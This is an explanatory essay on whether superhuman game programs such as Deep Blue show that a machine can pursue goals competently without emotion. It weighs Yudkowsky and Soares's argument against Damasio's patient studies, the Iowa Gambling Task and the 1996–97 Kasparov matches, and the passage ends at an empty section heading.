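# What superhuman game-playing systems show about competence without emotion

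## The claim that machines can win without feelings

Superhuman game-playing systems are computer programs that play games such as chess or Go better than any person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016, and the company's later programs AlphaZero and MuZero became even stronger without studying human games. The developers of these programs didn't build in anything they would call a feeling. Some writers on artificial intelligence therefore cite the programs as evidence that a machine can pursue a goal well without human emotions, and a few use that conclusion as part of an argument that advanced AI could be dangerous.

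Kasparov had ruled out such a defeat. In 1989 the journalist Thierry Paunin, interviewing him for the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, noted that two grandmasters had lost to computers and asked whether a computer would one day be world champion. Kasparov called the idea "Ridiculous!" He said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, which he said included intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. The chess historian Edward Winter reprints the exchange in *Kasparov Interviews*.

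In a *Playboy* interview the same year, which Winter also excerpts, Kasparov said he could calculate ten to fifteen moves ahead when every reply was forced. Such positions were rare, though. Usually a move had five answers, each of those had five more, and a player had to rely on intuition. He also said he liked to win, then corrected himself: "I love it, yes, I need it." He was a little more cautious in a book of forecasts published in 1996, the year before he lost to a computer. He said a computer would not beat him until at least 2010, or "maybe never", as one of the book's editors recalled in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007).

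In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people are. If invited to play, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, judged that Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved this. He wrote that the program could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" and could only produce a next move of extraordinary quality.

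### The argument from Deep Blue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss Kasparov's prediction in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Anthropomorphism is the error of assuming that a mind that works must be humanlike. "Mechanomorphism" is their word for the error of assuming that a machine must fit the stereotype of machines as rigid, literal and uninspired. They guess that Kasparov expected a computer to find the logical-looking moves and miss the creative ones, as if it were a human player with some abilities missing.

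Deep Blue had no enjoyment of chess and no wish to prove itself the best. It chose moves using a fairly simple way of scoring positions and a vast amount of calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a rising human player who suddenly lost those motives would be "crippled". Their absence didn't cripple Deep Blue, because its method of choosing moves didn't depend on them. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, also from the supplement, compares this to a robot arm, which works without the blood a human arm needs.

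Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A human player without emotion would play worse.
2. Deep Blue had no emotion and beat the world champion, and later programs play better than any human.
3. So emotion is one way to do the work that winning at chess requires, and not the only way.
4. So a machine might pursue other goals competently without emotion too.

Step 3 follows from step 2 alone. If a program without emotion wins, then winning without emotion is possible, whatever happens to people who lose their emotions. Step 1 explains why so many people expected otherwise. They knew, or thought they knew, what losing emotion would do to a person, and they assumed the same would be true of a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no experiment on chess players to support step 1. The nearest evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain injuries dulled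 their emotions and impaired their everyday decisions.

It is less clear that Deep Blue won by "a different kind of cognition", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it. In *Higher Games* (2007), an essay for MIT Technology Review, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought there was no evidence for a deep difference. He argued that Kasparov's brain, so far as anyone knows, is also a massive search engine with excellent ways of ignoring unpromising lines, and that calling this "intuition" only means Kasparov cannot tell how the good moves come to him. The argument holds whether Deep Blue did without feelings something close to what Kasparov did with them, as Dennett's view implies, or won by a different method, as Yudkowsky and Soares think.

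Dennett also noticed that lacking emotion could be an advantage. Human players try to intimidate and embarrass one another. These tactics don't work on a computer, so an opponent has to win by playing better chess.

### How the programs play

Chess and Go are *closed games*, meaning the rules do not change, every position has a definite list of legal moves, and a score or a rule settles who won. They are also *zero-sum*, because one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the two players' results always add up to zero, so neither has anything to gain by cooperating. Both are games of *perfect information*, since each player sees the whole position, unlike in poker, where players hide their cards.

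*Look-ahead search* means working through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In Kasparov's example, five plausible moves at every turn give 25 lines of play after two moves, 15,625 after six and nearly ten million after ten. A program therefore has to stop short of the end of the game and estimate how good the position is at that point.

The estimate comes from a *value function*, which takes a position and returns a number estimating how well the game will probably turn out. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a position from which a program wins 80 per cent of games and loses the rest has a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. In the simplest kind of search, the program works backwards from these numbers. It assumes that it will pick the highest value available on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest, and it plays the first move of the line that comes out best.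 Chess programmers call the value function an evaluation function. Deep Blue's engineers wrote theirs by hand, while later programs learned theirs.

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action in a situation a probability, such as 40 per cent for one knight move and almost zero for a pointless pawn move. A search can use the policy to concentrate on the likelier moves. *Reward* is the number that training pushes a learning system to maximise, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *self-play*, the program trains on games against itself. The result of each game supplies the reward, the training procedure adjusts the policy and the value function to fit what happened, and the adjusted program plays again.

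Several of these words come from human life and can mislead. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell uses the computer scientist Drew McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" for the habit of naming parts of a program after the mental abilities that researchers hope it has. One of her examples is a remark by AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, that late in a game the program "thought it would win". "Reward" is open to the same objection, because it refers to a number in a calculation, and calling that number a reward does not make it pleasant. But the number might still serve some of the functions that pleasure serves in an animal.

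### From one game to other goals

The argument from Deep Blue is an existence proof, meaning it shows that something is possible by giving an example. One example is enough to refute the claim that nothing can be competent at any task without emotion, because that claim covers every system and every task. But the claim also implies many narrower ones, such as that nothing can play chess well without emotion, or negotiate well, or run a company well. Deep Blue refutes the claim about chess but not the others. Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires a further premise, roughly that a machine can get by other means whatever emotion contributes to other tasks.

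Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for that premise. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* they consider the objection that a mind without curiosity would never learn anything it did not already know it needed. They reply that this is a false choice between delight in discovery and no investigation at all. Curiosity is useful because it leads a mind to collect information that later proves useful, and a system can estimate that benefit, which decision theorists call the value of information. Suppose that digging up a discoloured patch of ground costs 2 coins and that one patch in a hundred hides 500. The average return is 5 coins, so a system that has kept count of past digs can work out that digging is worthwhile without feeling curious about what is down there.

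Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom the same way. If a program has a row of levers that pay out different amounts, and too little time to pull them all, it should sample some, work out how much the payouts vary, and then settle on one. It should try new levers for as long as doing so is likely to increase its total payout.

These examples are persuasive about curiosity and boredom because the function of each is easy to specify. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* extends the same account to most of human psychology, including friendship and honour, but their functions are harder to specify and the proposed substitutes are mostly hypothetical. The paper also appeals to AIXI, an idealised reasoner defined by a one-line equation. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.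 No step involves a feeling. But AIXI would need infinite computing power, as the paper acknowledges, and that limits what it can show here. One plausible use of emotion is to save a creature from having to think everything through, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need that shortcut.

Mitchell makes the main objection to the further premise. She borrows the term "first-step fallacy" from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the belief that any success on a narrow task lies on a continuous path to general intelligence, and her first example is the reception of Deep Blue. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell also denies that anything in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality" separable from emotion. Human intelligence seems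 to her to be a tightly integrated system in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense depend on one another. She thinks that Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two well-known writers on AI risk, overlook this when they imagine a superintelligence single-mindedly making paperclips.

Her evidence, though, is about human beings. It supports step 1, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept, but it cannot show that every general intelligence must be built like ours. It matters more for the burden of proof. When she wrote, the only general intelligence anyone could study had emotions, and a chess program is weak evidence that general intelligence can exist without them.

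When AlphaGo won in 2016, the columnist Jason Lim argued in *Can AlphaGo cry?* that machines can do without emotion in some tasks but not others. Go has fixed rules and a finite board, so a machine can optimise. But Lim argued that without emotion a machine cannot make a decision that means anything in a social setting, such as a husband's choice of a French restaurant because his wife is missing a trip to Paris. Kasparov came to a similar position after his defeat. In *Range against the machine*, an interview with Robotics and Automation News, he granted that the machine had a form of intelligence but expected a "vast territory based on emotional response" to remain human. Both men may be wrong about which tasks require emotion, but they are right that a board game does not test this.

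### Three questions about emotion

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions about a system: whether it feels anything, whether something in it serves the function of an emotion, and whether it needs human emotions in particular.

The first is about conscious experience. Deep Blue almost certainly had none, and Yudkowsky and Soares guess that most AIs smarter than humans would have none either. They add that consciousness may still arise even if it isn't necessary. *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that when they write that a machine "wants" something, they mean only that it behaves as if it did, by steering towards an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. A chess program does this on the board whether or not it feels an urge to win.

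The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give emotion two core functions: it interprets a situation in light of what matters to the creature, and it then reorganises attention, speed of decision and readiness to act. They do not treat a lack of conscious feeling as disqualifying, so on a definition like theirs a machine could have an emotion in the functional sense and feel nothing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, describe a modest candidate for such an emotion in a humanoid robot called iCub, which moves more cautiously and cuts back its activity as its battery runs down. This behaviour arises because an empty battery would stop the robot from finishing its task, and no programmer labelled it anxiety.

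*Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya 2024) shows how easily these two questions merge. Vaidya describes a "naïve argument" that machines cannot have emotions, because emotions essentially involve feelings and machines cannot feel. He disputes the first premise. Emotions have felt, bodily and cognitive sides, and he thinks the cognitive side, the judgement involved, is the essential one, at least for anger. If he is right, we can't conclude that Deep Blue had no emotion from the fact that it felt nothing, without looking at how the program worked. Step 2 of the argument is therefore open to dispute if "emotion" means a function, though not if it means a feeling.

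Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest when it concerns human emotions in particular, and they apply it to fears as well as hopes about AI. They reject the idea that future AIs will resent unpaid work and take revenge, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry behind human vengefulness. The same reasoning counts against expecting such a machine to be kind.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, seems to contradict Yudkowsky and Soares. It raises the possibility that emotions "or functional analogues" are a convergent solution, meaning that different ways of building a general intelligence would tend to produce them. But this is a claim about function, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe value of information as a role that many kinds of mind could fill. The two positions are compatible if simply calculating that value counts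 as a functional analogue of curiosity. They conflict if an analogue must share more with the human emotion than its output, such as a lasting shift in attention. In that case, a program that wins at chess without such an analogue shows only that chess doesn't require one.

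## What emotion contributes to human decisions

Most of the evidence that people decide badly without emotion comes from neurological patients, especially one man whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985 under the initials EVR. Damasio later made him famous as "Elliot" in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994).

Elliot was in his thirties, with a wife, children and a good job at a business firm, when he developed severe headaches and began to neglect his work. He had a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes that cover the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange and was pressing both frontal lobes upwards. Surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had damaged. Most of the damage was to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, and was greater on the right side. The areas that control movement and speech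 were intact.

After the operation Elliot needed prompting to get ready for work. When sorting a client's documents, he might spend all day reading one of them, or an afternoon wondering whether to sort by date or by size. His employer dismissed him. Despite his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a scheme with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and so did a short second one. Several professionals had declared his mind sound, so he couldn't get disability benefits until Damasio explained that his failures had a neurological cause.

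The professionals' view was understandable, because Elliot's IQ was in the superior range and his memory, attention, language and arithmetic were normal. Damasio expected him to fail the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Most patients with frontal damage do badly on it, but Elliot found it easy.

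Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then gave Elliot five tests of social reasoning. In one, he had to suggest how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot might keep the spouse from getting angry. In another, he had to say what might happen after a bank teller handed over too much money. He did at least as well as healthy people on these tests. At the end of one session, after producing a long list of workable plans, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

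Damasio took some time to notice how little emotion Elliot showed. Elliot described his own ruin with detachment, and Damasio felt that he suffered more from hearing the story than Elliot did from telling it. After one of many sessions of looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, Elliot said that subjects that used to stir him no longer did. Damasio began to suspect that Elliot reasoned too coldly to assign different values to different options. He reported the same combination of flat emotion and poor decisions in all twelve patients with similar damage whom he had studied by then.

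### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. "Somatic" means bodily, and a somatic marker is a bodily signal, learned from past outcomes, that marks an option as good or bad before a person has reasoned it through. It is supposed to work like this:

1. A person chooses an option, it turns out badly, and the result puts the body into an unpleasant state.
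2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. When the person considers the option again, or thinks of the outcome, the link brings the state back.
4. The returning state acts as an alarm. If the earlier outcome was good, it acts as an incentive instead. The person may notice a gut feeling, or nothing at all.
5. The person quickly drops the options that set off alarms and reasons about the few that remain.

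On this account, Elliot could still list his options and foresee their consequences, but he didn't feel warned away from any of them or drawn toward any, so he had no quick way to stop deliberating. Cases like his suggest that reasoning depends on some way of judging what is worth choosing. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has retold one such case as a lesson about value functions. Markers would also spare people from weighing every fact that might matter, a difficulty related to what philosophers call the frame problem.

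Damasio added that the brain can learn to skip the body and produce the pattern of activity that the bodily state would have caused, "as if" the state had occurred. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a person whose body shows no reaction might still have a marker in the brain.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Because Elliot passed the existing tests, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed one that was more like his daily life, with repeated choices and unknown odds. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues lent each player $2,000 in play money and set out four decks of cards. Players turned over one card at a time from any deck and tried to make as much money as possible. The game stopped after 100 cards, though players didn't know this in advance.

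Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from decks C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty. Over ten cards, the penalties add up to $1,250 in each of the first two decks and $250 in each of the others:

- **Deck A or B:** 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
- **Deck C or D:** 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

On average, a card from a bad deck loses $25 and a card from a good deck gains $25. Players have to rely on a rough impression of these averages. Even people with superior memories could not work out the net figures as they played when researchers asked them to keep track aloud.

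The 44 healthy players tried every deck, favoured A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did the same. EVR and six patients with similar damage kept going back to A and B. EVR played three more times, the last after a six-month gap, and did not improve. The experiment shows that the problem can be measured in a laboratory. It can't show how often this kind of damage leads to poor decisions, because the researchers picked the other six patients partly for their poor decisions in everyday life.

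In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared healthy players with patients who had prefrontal damage. They added a measure of emotion, skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats very slightly, and recorded it in the few seconds before each choice and after it. They also interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it.

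Both groups reacted after a win or a loss. The healthy players also began to react before choosing, and more strongly before choosing from a bad deck. According to the researchers, these reactions and a preference for the good decks appeared before the players had any idea which decks were better. Players reported a hunch at about card 50 on average. Some could explain the game at about card 80, while others never could but still chose well.

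The patients showed no such reaction before choosing. Several worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. The researchers concluded that people can choose well without consciously knowing which options are good, and can choose badly even when they do know. The finding about the patients matters more for understanding emotion because it reproduces Elliot's trouble on a small scale.

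### What the players knew

*A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) challenged the finding about healthy players. Maia and McClelland suspected that vague questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", had missed much of what the players knew. Twenty students answered the original questions as they played. Another twenty answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points, rating each deck, estimating its average result and naming the deck they would choose if they had to stick to one.

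Each time the game stopped, most of the students given the questionnaire could name one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. They named a good deck more reliably than they chose one. Nearly all who were choosing well could give estimates that justified their choice. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant.

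Researchers also questioned what the skin reaction meant. In the original game, the bad decks have payoffs that are both worse and more variable. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players reacted more strongly before choosing from the good decks, which they still preferred. The reaction may therefore reflect uncertainty about the next card rather than a sense that the deck is bad.

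The patients may also have failed because they had trouble with what psychologists call reversal learning, which here means abandoning a preference that the early cards taught them. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. This result is the hardest for Damasio's hypothesis to explain, because patients without somatic markers should have failed the reordered game too.

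In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their theory had never depended on players not knowing which decks were bad, since an emotional signal could help someone act on what they already know. They argued that giving up an option that used to pay requires an emotional "stop" signal. They also asked why, if the skin reaction comes from knowing which decks are bad, patients who knew this did not react.

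Maia and McClelland had already suggested, in answer to that question, that the damage might cut off a patient's knowledge from both choice and bodily reactions. In their 2005 response to the Iowa group, they added that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps to select actions. A stop signal could take that route without passing through the body. They accepted that they had not disproved the hypothesis, but said that no evidence required it.

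The critics have the better case about the body's role. But in their own explanation, the ventromedial cortex still sends a signal that guides choice. Whether that signal is an emotion depends partly on the definition, since an emotion in the functional sense need not involve sweating or a feeling in the stomach.

Later reviewers have been more confident about the patients' poor performance than about Damasio's explanation of it. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence observed that the evidence for somatic markers came largely from this one card game, and judged that the usual interpretation was undermined because players could work out the payoffs consciously. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, reported that newer experiments had confirmed the patients' difficulty, but considered the exact mechanism unsettled. In one study of 344 people, poor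 play was most closely associated with ventromedial damage.

### When less emotion pays

Damasio also knew of a patient with ventromedial damage who had benefited from feeling less. The man was driving on an icy road where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. He remembered not to brake, steered gently and drove on.

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, retold that story and tested the idea with a betting game. They gave each participant $20 in play money, to be exchanged later for a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so a bet returned $1.25 on average. It made sense to bet every time, and someone who did so had only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20.

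Fifteen of the participants had damage to brain areas involved in emotion, and all fifteen had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area Elliot lost. Four had damage to areas on the right side of the brain that register the state of the body, and three had damage to the amygdala, which is important for fear. The comparison patients had damage to an outer part of the frontal lobes and had done well on the task.

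| | Patients with damage to emotion areas | Healthy participants | Comparison patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 15 | 19 | 7 |
| Rounds in which they bet | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Bets after a losing round | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Bets after a winning round | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |
| Sum to expect at that rate of betting | $24.19 | $22.88 | $23.04 |

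All three groups bet often at first. The healthy participants and the comparison patients then became more cautious, especially after losing, although losing one toss doesn't change the odds of the next. The patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet about as often after a loss as after a win.

The betting rates are better evidence than the winnings. Each bet adds 25 cents on average, which gives the expected sums in the last row. The two groups of patients finished $5.63 apart, but the difference in how often they bet accounts for only about $1.15 of that, and most of the rest was luck with the coin.

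The patients may have bet more often because they were readier to take risks or less affected by losing, rather than because they judged the bet better. Either tendency would lose a player money with decks A and B but make money on this coin. Shiv and colleagues did not include an unfavourable bet, which would have helped to distinguish good judgement from indifference to loss. They noted that their participants knew the odds, whereas players of the card game had to discover them, and that emotion might be useful in one situation and harmful in the other.

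### What else the damage takes away

The damage in these patients affected more than emotion, so they don't reliably show what anyone would be like without it, though they are often treated as if they do. Elliot's test scores make it look as if he lost little else, but studies of larger groups have found many other problems. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who have trouble imagining the future, who come up with fewer workable solutions to an awkward situation than healthy people do, and who keep choosing a food after eating their fill of it. Some prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third, but do not reliably choose the first over the third.

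The damage also doesn't always remove feeling. In one experiment that Schneider and Koenigs cite, patients reported normal emotions when researchers tried to put them in different moods, and more negative feeling than usual in their lives overall. Unstable preferences might count as a loss of emotion in the functional sense, because part of an emotion's function is to signal what matters. Difficulty imagining the future is harder to count as a loss of emotion, and it could disrupt a person's plans whatever they felt.

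So the evidence does not establish the first premise of the argument from Deep Blue, that a human player without emotion would play worse. None of these experiments tested anyone at chess. Emotion probably helps people choose when the options are open-ended and the odds unknown, but it can lead them to refuse a good bet when the odds are known.

The closest case is a New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Brickner described in 1932 as "patient A". Damasio retells his story in *Descartes' Error*. The man had lost even more of his frontal lobes than Elliot, to a tumour and the operation to remove it, and his emotions had become shallow. He could still play checkers well, but he never went back to work. He stayed at home planning his return and didn't carry out even the simplest of his plans. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a chess player with the same injury might still find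 good moves and be unable to keep up the years of practice that a champion needs.

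## Deep Blue: searching ahead with a simple evaluation

Deep Blue chose its moves by *minimax*, a look-ahead search for the move that gives the program the highest score if the opponent plays to minimise that score.

Suppose the program can play move A, B or C, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the position after each reply in pawns, so a score of +1 is about as good for the program as having an extra pawn.

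| Program's move | Score after the first reply | Score after the second reply | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −2 | not examined | −2 at best |
| C | +2 | +4 | +2 |

If the program plays A, the opponent will choose the second reply, so A is worth only +1. The opponent won't allow the +4 after C, so C is worth +2 and the program plays it.

The program doesn't need the missing score to reject B. It has already found that A guarantees +1. The first reply to B shows that B is worth at most −2, because the opponent will choose the second reply only if it is worse for the program. B is therefore inferior to A, and the program can move on to C. Programmers call this *alpha-beta pruning*. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, here +1, and beta is the matching limit for the opponent, which matters in deeper trees.

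Alpha-beta pruning never changes the value of the best move, but it can greatly reduce the number of positions the program has to score. Kasparov's five plausible moves a turn produce nearly ten million positions after ten moves. If the program happens to examine the best move first every time, it has to score only 2 × 5⁵ − 1 = 6,249 of them.

Like alpha-beta search, somatic markers in Damasio's theory spare people from reasoning about bad options. But a marker is a guess based on past experience, so it can rule out a good option. Alpha-beta stops examining a move only after finding a reply that makes that move worse, by the program's own scores, than one it has already examined.

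### The 1997 machine

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the 1997 version of Deep Blue around 480 chess chips, 16 in each of 30 linked computers. The computers' ordinary processors searched the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched further and scored the positions they reached.

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips would have reached about a billion, but the machine couldn't keep them all fully busy. Its engineers reported an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match, and close to 200 million when the position was quiet. Popular accounts usually give the 200 million figure. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two billion, which is at least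 ten times too high.

Deep Blue typically looked 10 to 12 *plies* (single moves by either player) ahead in about three minutes. A search that always stopped at the same depth would make silly mistakes. If it stopped just after the program's queen captured a pawn, it would count the extra pawn but miss the opponent's next move, which takes the queen. Deep Blue therefore searched much further along forcing lines, such as a series of checks and captures, or moves that left only one good reply.

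The evaluation function added up points for features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It was simple in that it scored a position without any plan or memory of how the game had gone, but it was large. Hsu said it had over 6,000 positional parameters, according to *Komodo 8* (Albert Silver, 2014). The engineers set most of the values by hand, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time from August 1996 testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge.

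Grandmasters also helped to prepare an opening book, a store of moves to play at the start of a game. When a position was not in the book, the program could consult a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and favour moves that had been played in them. Deep Blue had no feelings about chess, but it relied on the conclusions of people who did, so it is weaker evidence about competence without emotion than a program that learned without human games.

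### The pawn sacrifice of 1996

Kasparov lost his first game against Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996. During the game, the machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. In *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said he might have played it himself. The move damaged his pawn structure and opened up the board while his king was somewhat exposed. He saw no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, but he sensed that it probably could.

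Kasparov had thought that a computer could never judge a pawn sacrifice to be worthwhile. He later learned that Deep Blue had instead calculated all the way to the recovery of the pawn six moves later, so by its own scoring it hadn't sacrificed anything. Human players need a feeling for loose pawns partly because they can't calculate every line that far.

Late in the same game, with its own king under attack, Deep Blue spent two moves capturing a stray pawn. TIME's *Kasparov* (1996) compared this to a general at Gettysburg who sends his men to pick apples just before the enemy charges, having calculated that they will be back with half a second to spare. Deep Blue had worked out the danger it faced, but a human player would have been right to be afraid, because fear makes people cautious about dangers they can't fully work out.

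Kasparov won three of the next five games and drew the other two, taking the match 4–2. He did it by giving Deep Blue no concrete goal to calculate towards, such as winning material or attacking the king. Without one, he wrote, the machine played without a plan. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. A human would have dismissed the change as meaningless, but Deep Blue had to start calculating and didn't find a good plan. Search could replace judgement only when the consequences of a move came soon enough for the search to reach them.

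### The rematch and Kasparov's nerves

Deep Blue won its rematch against Kasparov in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Chabris pointed out in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov's world title was not at stake.

Kasparov won game 1. In game 2 Deep Blue outplayed him, and on move 37 it passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet bishop move that left him without counterplay. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov wrote that this choice showed "a very human sense of danger". He resigned after the machine's 45th move.

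Other players soon found a queen move that might have saved Kasparov by letting him give check repeatedly until the game was drawn. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that his team waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine. He thought for five minutes before agreeing that he had missed a draw. He explained in his essay that he had trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not have overlooked such a defence.

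Most later analysis, though not all, supports the draw. The Independent reported during the match that IBM's team gave the queen move to Deep Blue, which after several minutes also scored the position as a draw. In 2014 Silver checked the position with Komodo 8, a much stronger program, and concluded that the queen move would have saved the game. A reader replied that a deeper search with the same program found no forced draw. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, one poster reported that Kasparov's later book, *Deep Thinking*, calls the position lost. Others in the discussion ran newer engines and found no clear win. Either way, Kasparov resigned without testing a defence that the machine had not predicted.

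Kasparov also began to suspect that a human had helped Deep Blue, because he couldn't understand how a machine could find the bishop move and then miss what looked like an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat called the accusation unsubstantiated and thought the explanation was obvious to anyone who wrote chess programs. Deep Blue had at first preferred a queen move that won material. As it searched deeper, that move's score fell because Kasparov would get too much in return, and after about 15 minutes the program settled on the bishop move. It could search deep enough to see this, but not quite deep enough to see the draw. IBM had not given Kasparov the complete printouts he asked for, which didn't ease his suspicion, and it didn't release the machine's full logs until 2000.

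On its 44th move in game 1, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move with no obvious purpose. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver attributed it to a bug in which the program couldn't settle on a move and fell back on a fail-safe. He proposed that Kasparov mistook the move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost game 2 as a result. TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* took up the idea. The bug is plausible, but the popular story about its effect on Kasparov rests on Silver's inference. Kasparov wrote soon after the match that his strategy had "worked perfectly" in game 1, and that it was game 2 that "left a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating fully afterwards.

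Kasparov described Deep Blue as "psychologically stable, undisturbed and unconcerned about anything going on around it". He complained that a hostile atmosphere could affect only him, and put himself at "50% of my psychological stability". Schaeffer and Plaat, who watched the games in New York, saw him go from supremely confident after game 1 to dejected after game 4, when he hardly seemed to care that he might have missed a win. In game 6 he made a known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves.

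Even so, the match is poor evidence that Kasparov lost because of emotion. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had mixed up the order of two moves in game 6, but he later said he had chosen the risky opening on purpose, because he didn't expect a computer to sacrifice a knight without an immediate gain. If so, the cause was a wrong belief about the machine and not necessarily a failure of nerve. Schaeffer and Plaat also blamed his poor preparation and his use of openings he rarely played, and they thought Deep Blue had improved a lot. Kasparov had also been just as emotional at the board in earlier years, when he won.

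Deep Blue's steady play also depended on its human team, who adjusted the program between games and restarted it when it crashed. Kasparov recalled in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* that not knowing what the team did during a restart was "psychologically very unpleasant".

### The brute-force objection

Many people concluded that Deep Blue had won by brute force, not intelligence. In May 1997 the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in The Weekly Standard that machines designed to imitate human thinking had failed at chess, while the successful ones "simply calculate". Schaeffer and Plaat admired the machine but called its play an "illusion of intelligence". Kasparov had asked, after the pawn sacrifice, whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons from his.

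The argument from Deep Blue doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns results, not resemblance to human thought. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a good creative move also tends to win. A program that searches for winning moves will therefore find some that look creative, and no moves are available only to players "who have deviousness in their hearts".

The objection is stronger against extending the argument from chess to other goals. Deep Blue could try out a move, follow its consequences exactly and take it back, millions of times a second and at no risk. Elliot could not test decisions about his savings this way. A machine can't replace judgement with this kind of search when nobody can reliably simulate the consequences.

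"Brute force" also only partly describes how Deep Blue won. In 1996 it lost its match against Kasparov even though it examined about 100 million positions a second, a 33-million-to-one advantage according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (BYTE, 1997). Before the rematch the engineers roughly doubled its speed, but they considered its searching already good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which encoded human judgement about chess in thousands of numbers. Hsu reportedly told an audience that a single chess chip, slowed down five to ten times, had beaten commercial programs 10–0, and he credited the work on avoiding typical computer weaknesses.

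### Stronger engines with better judgement

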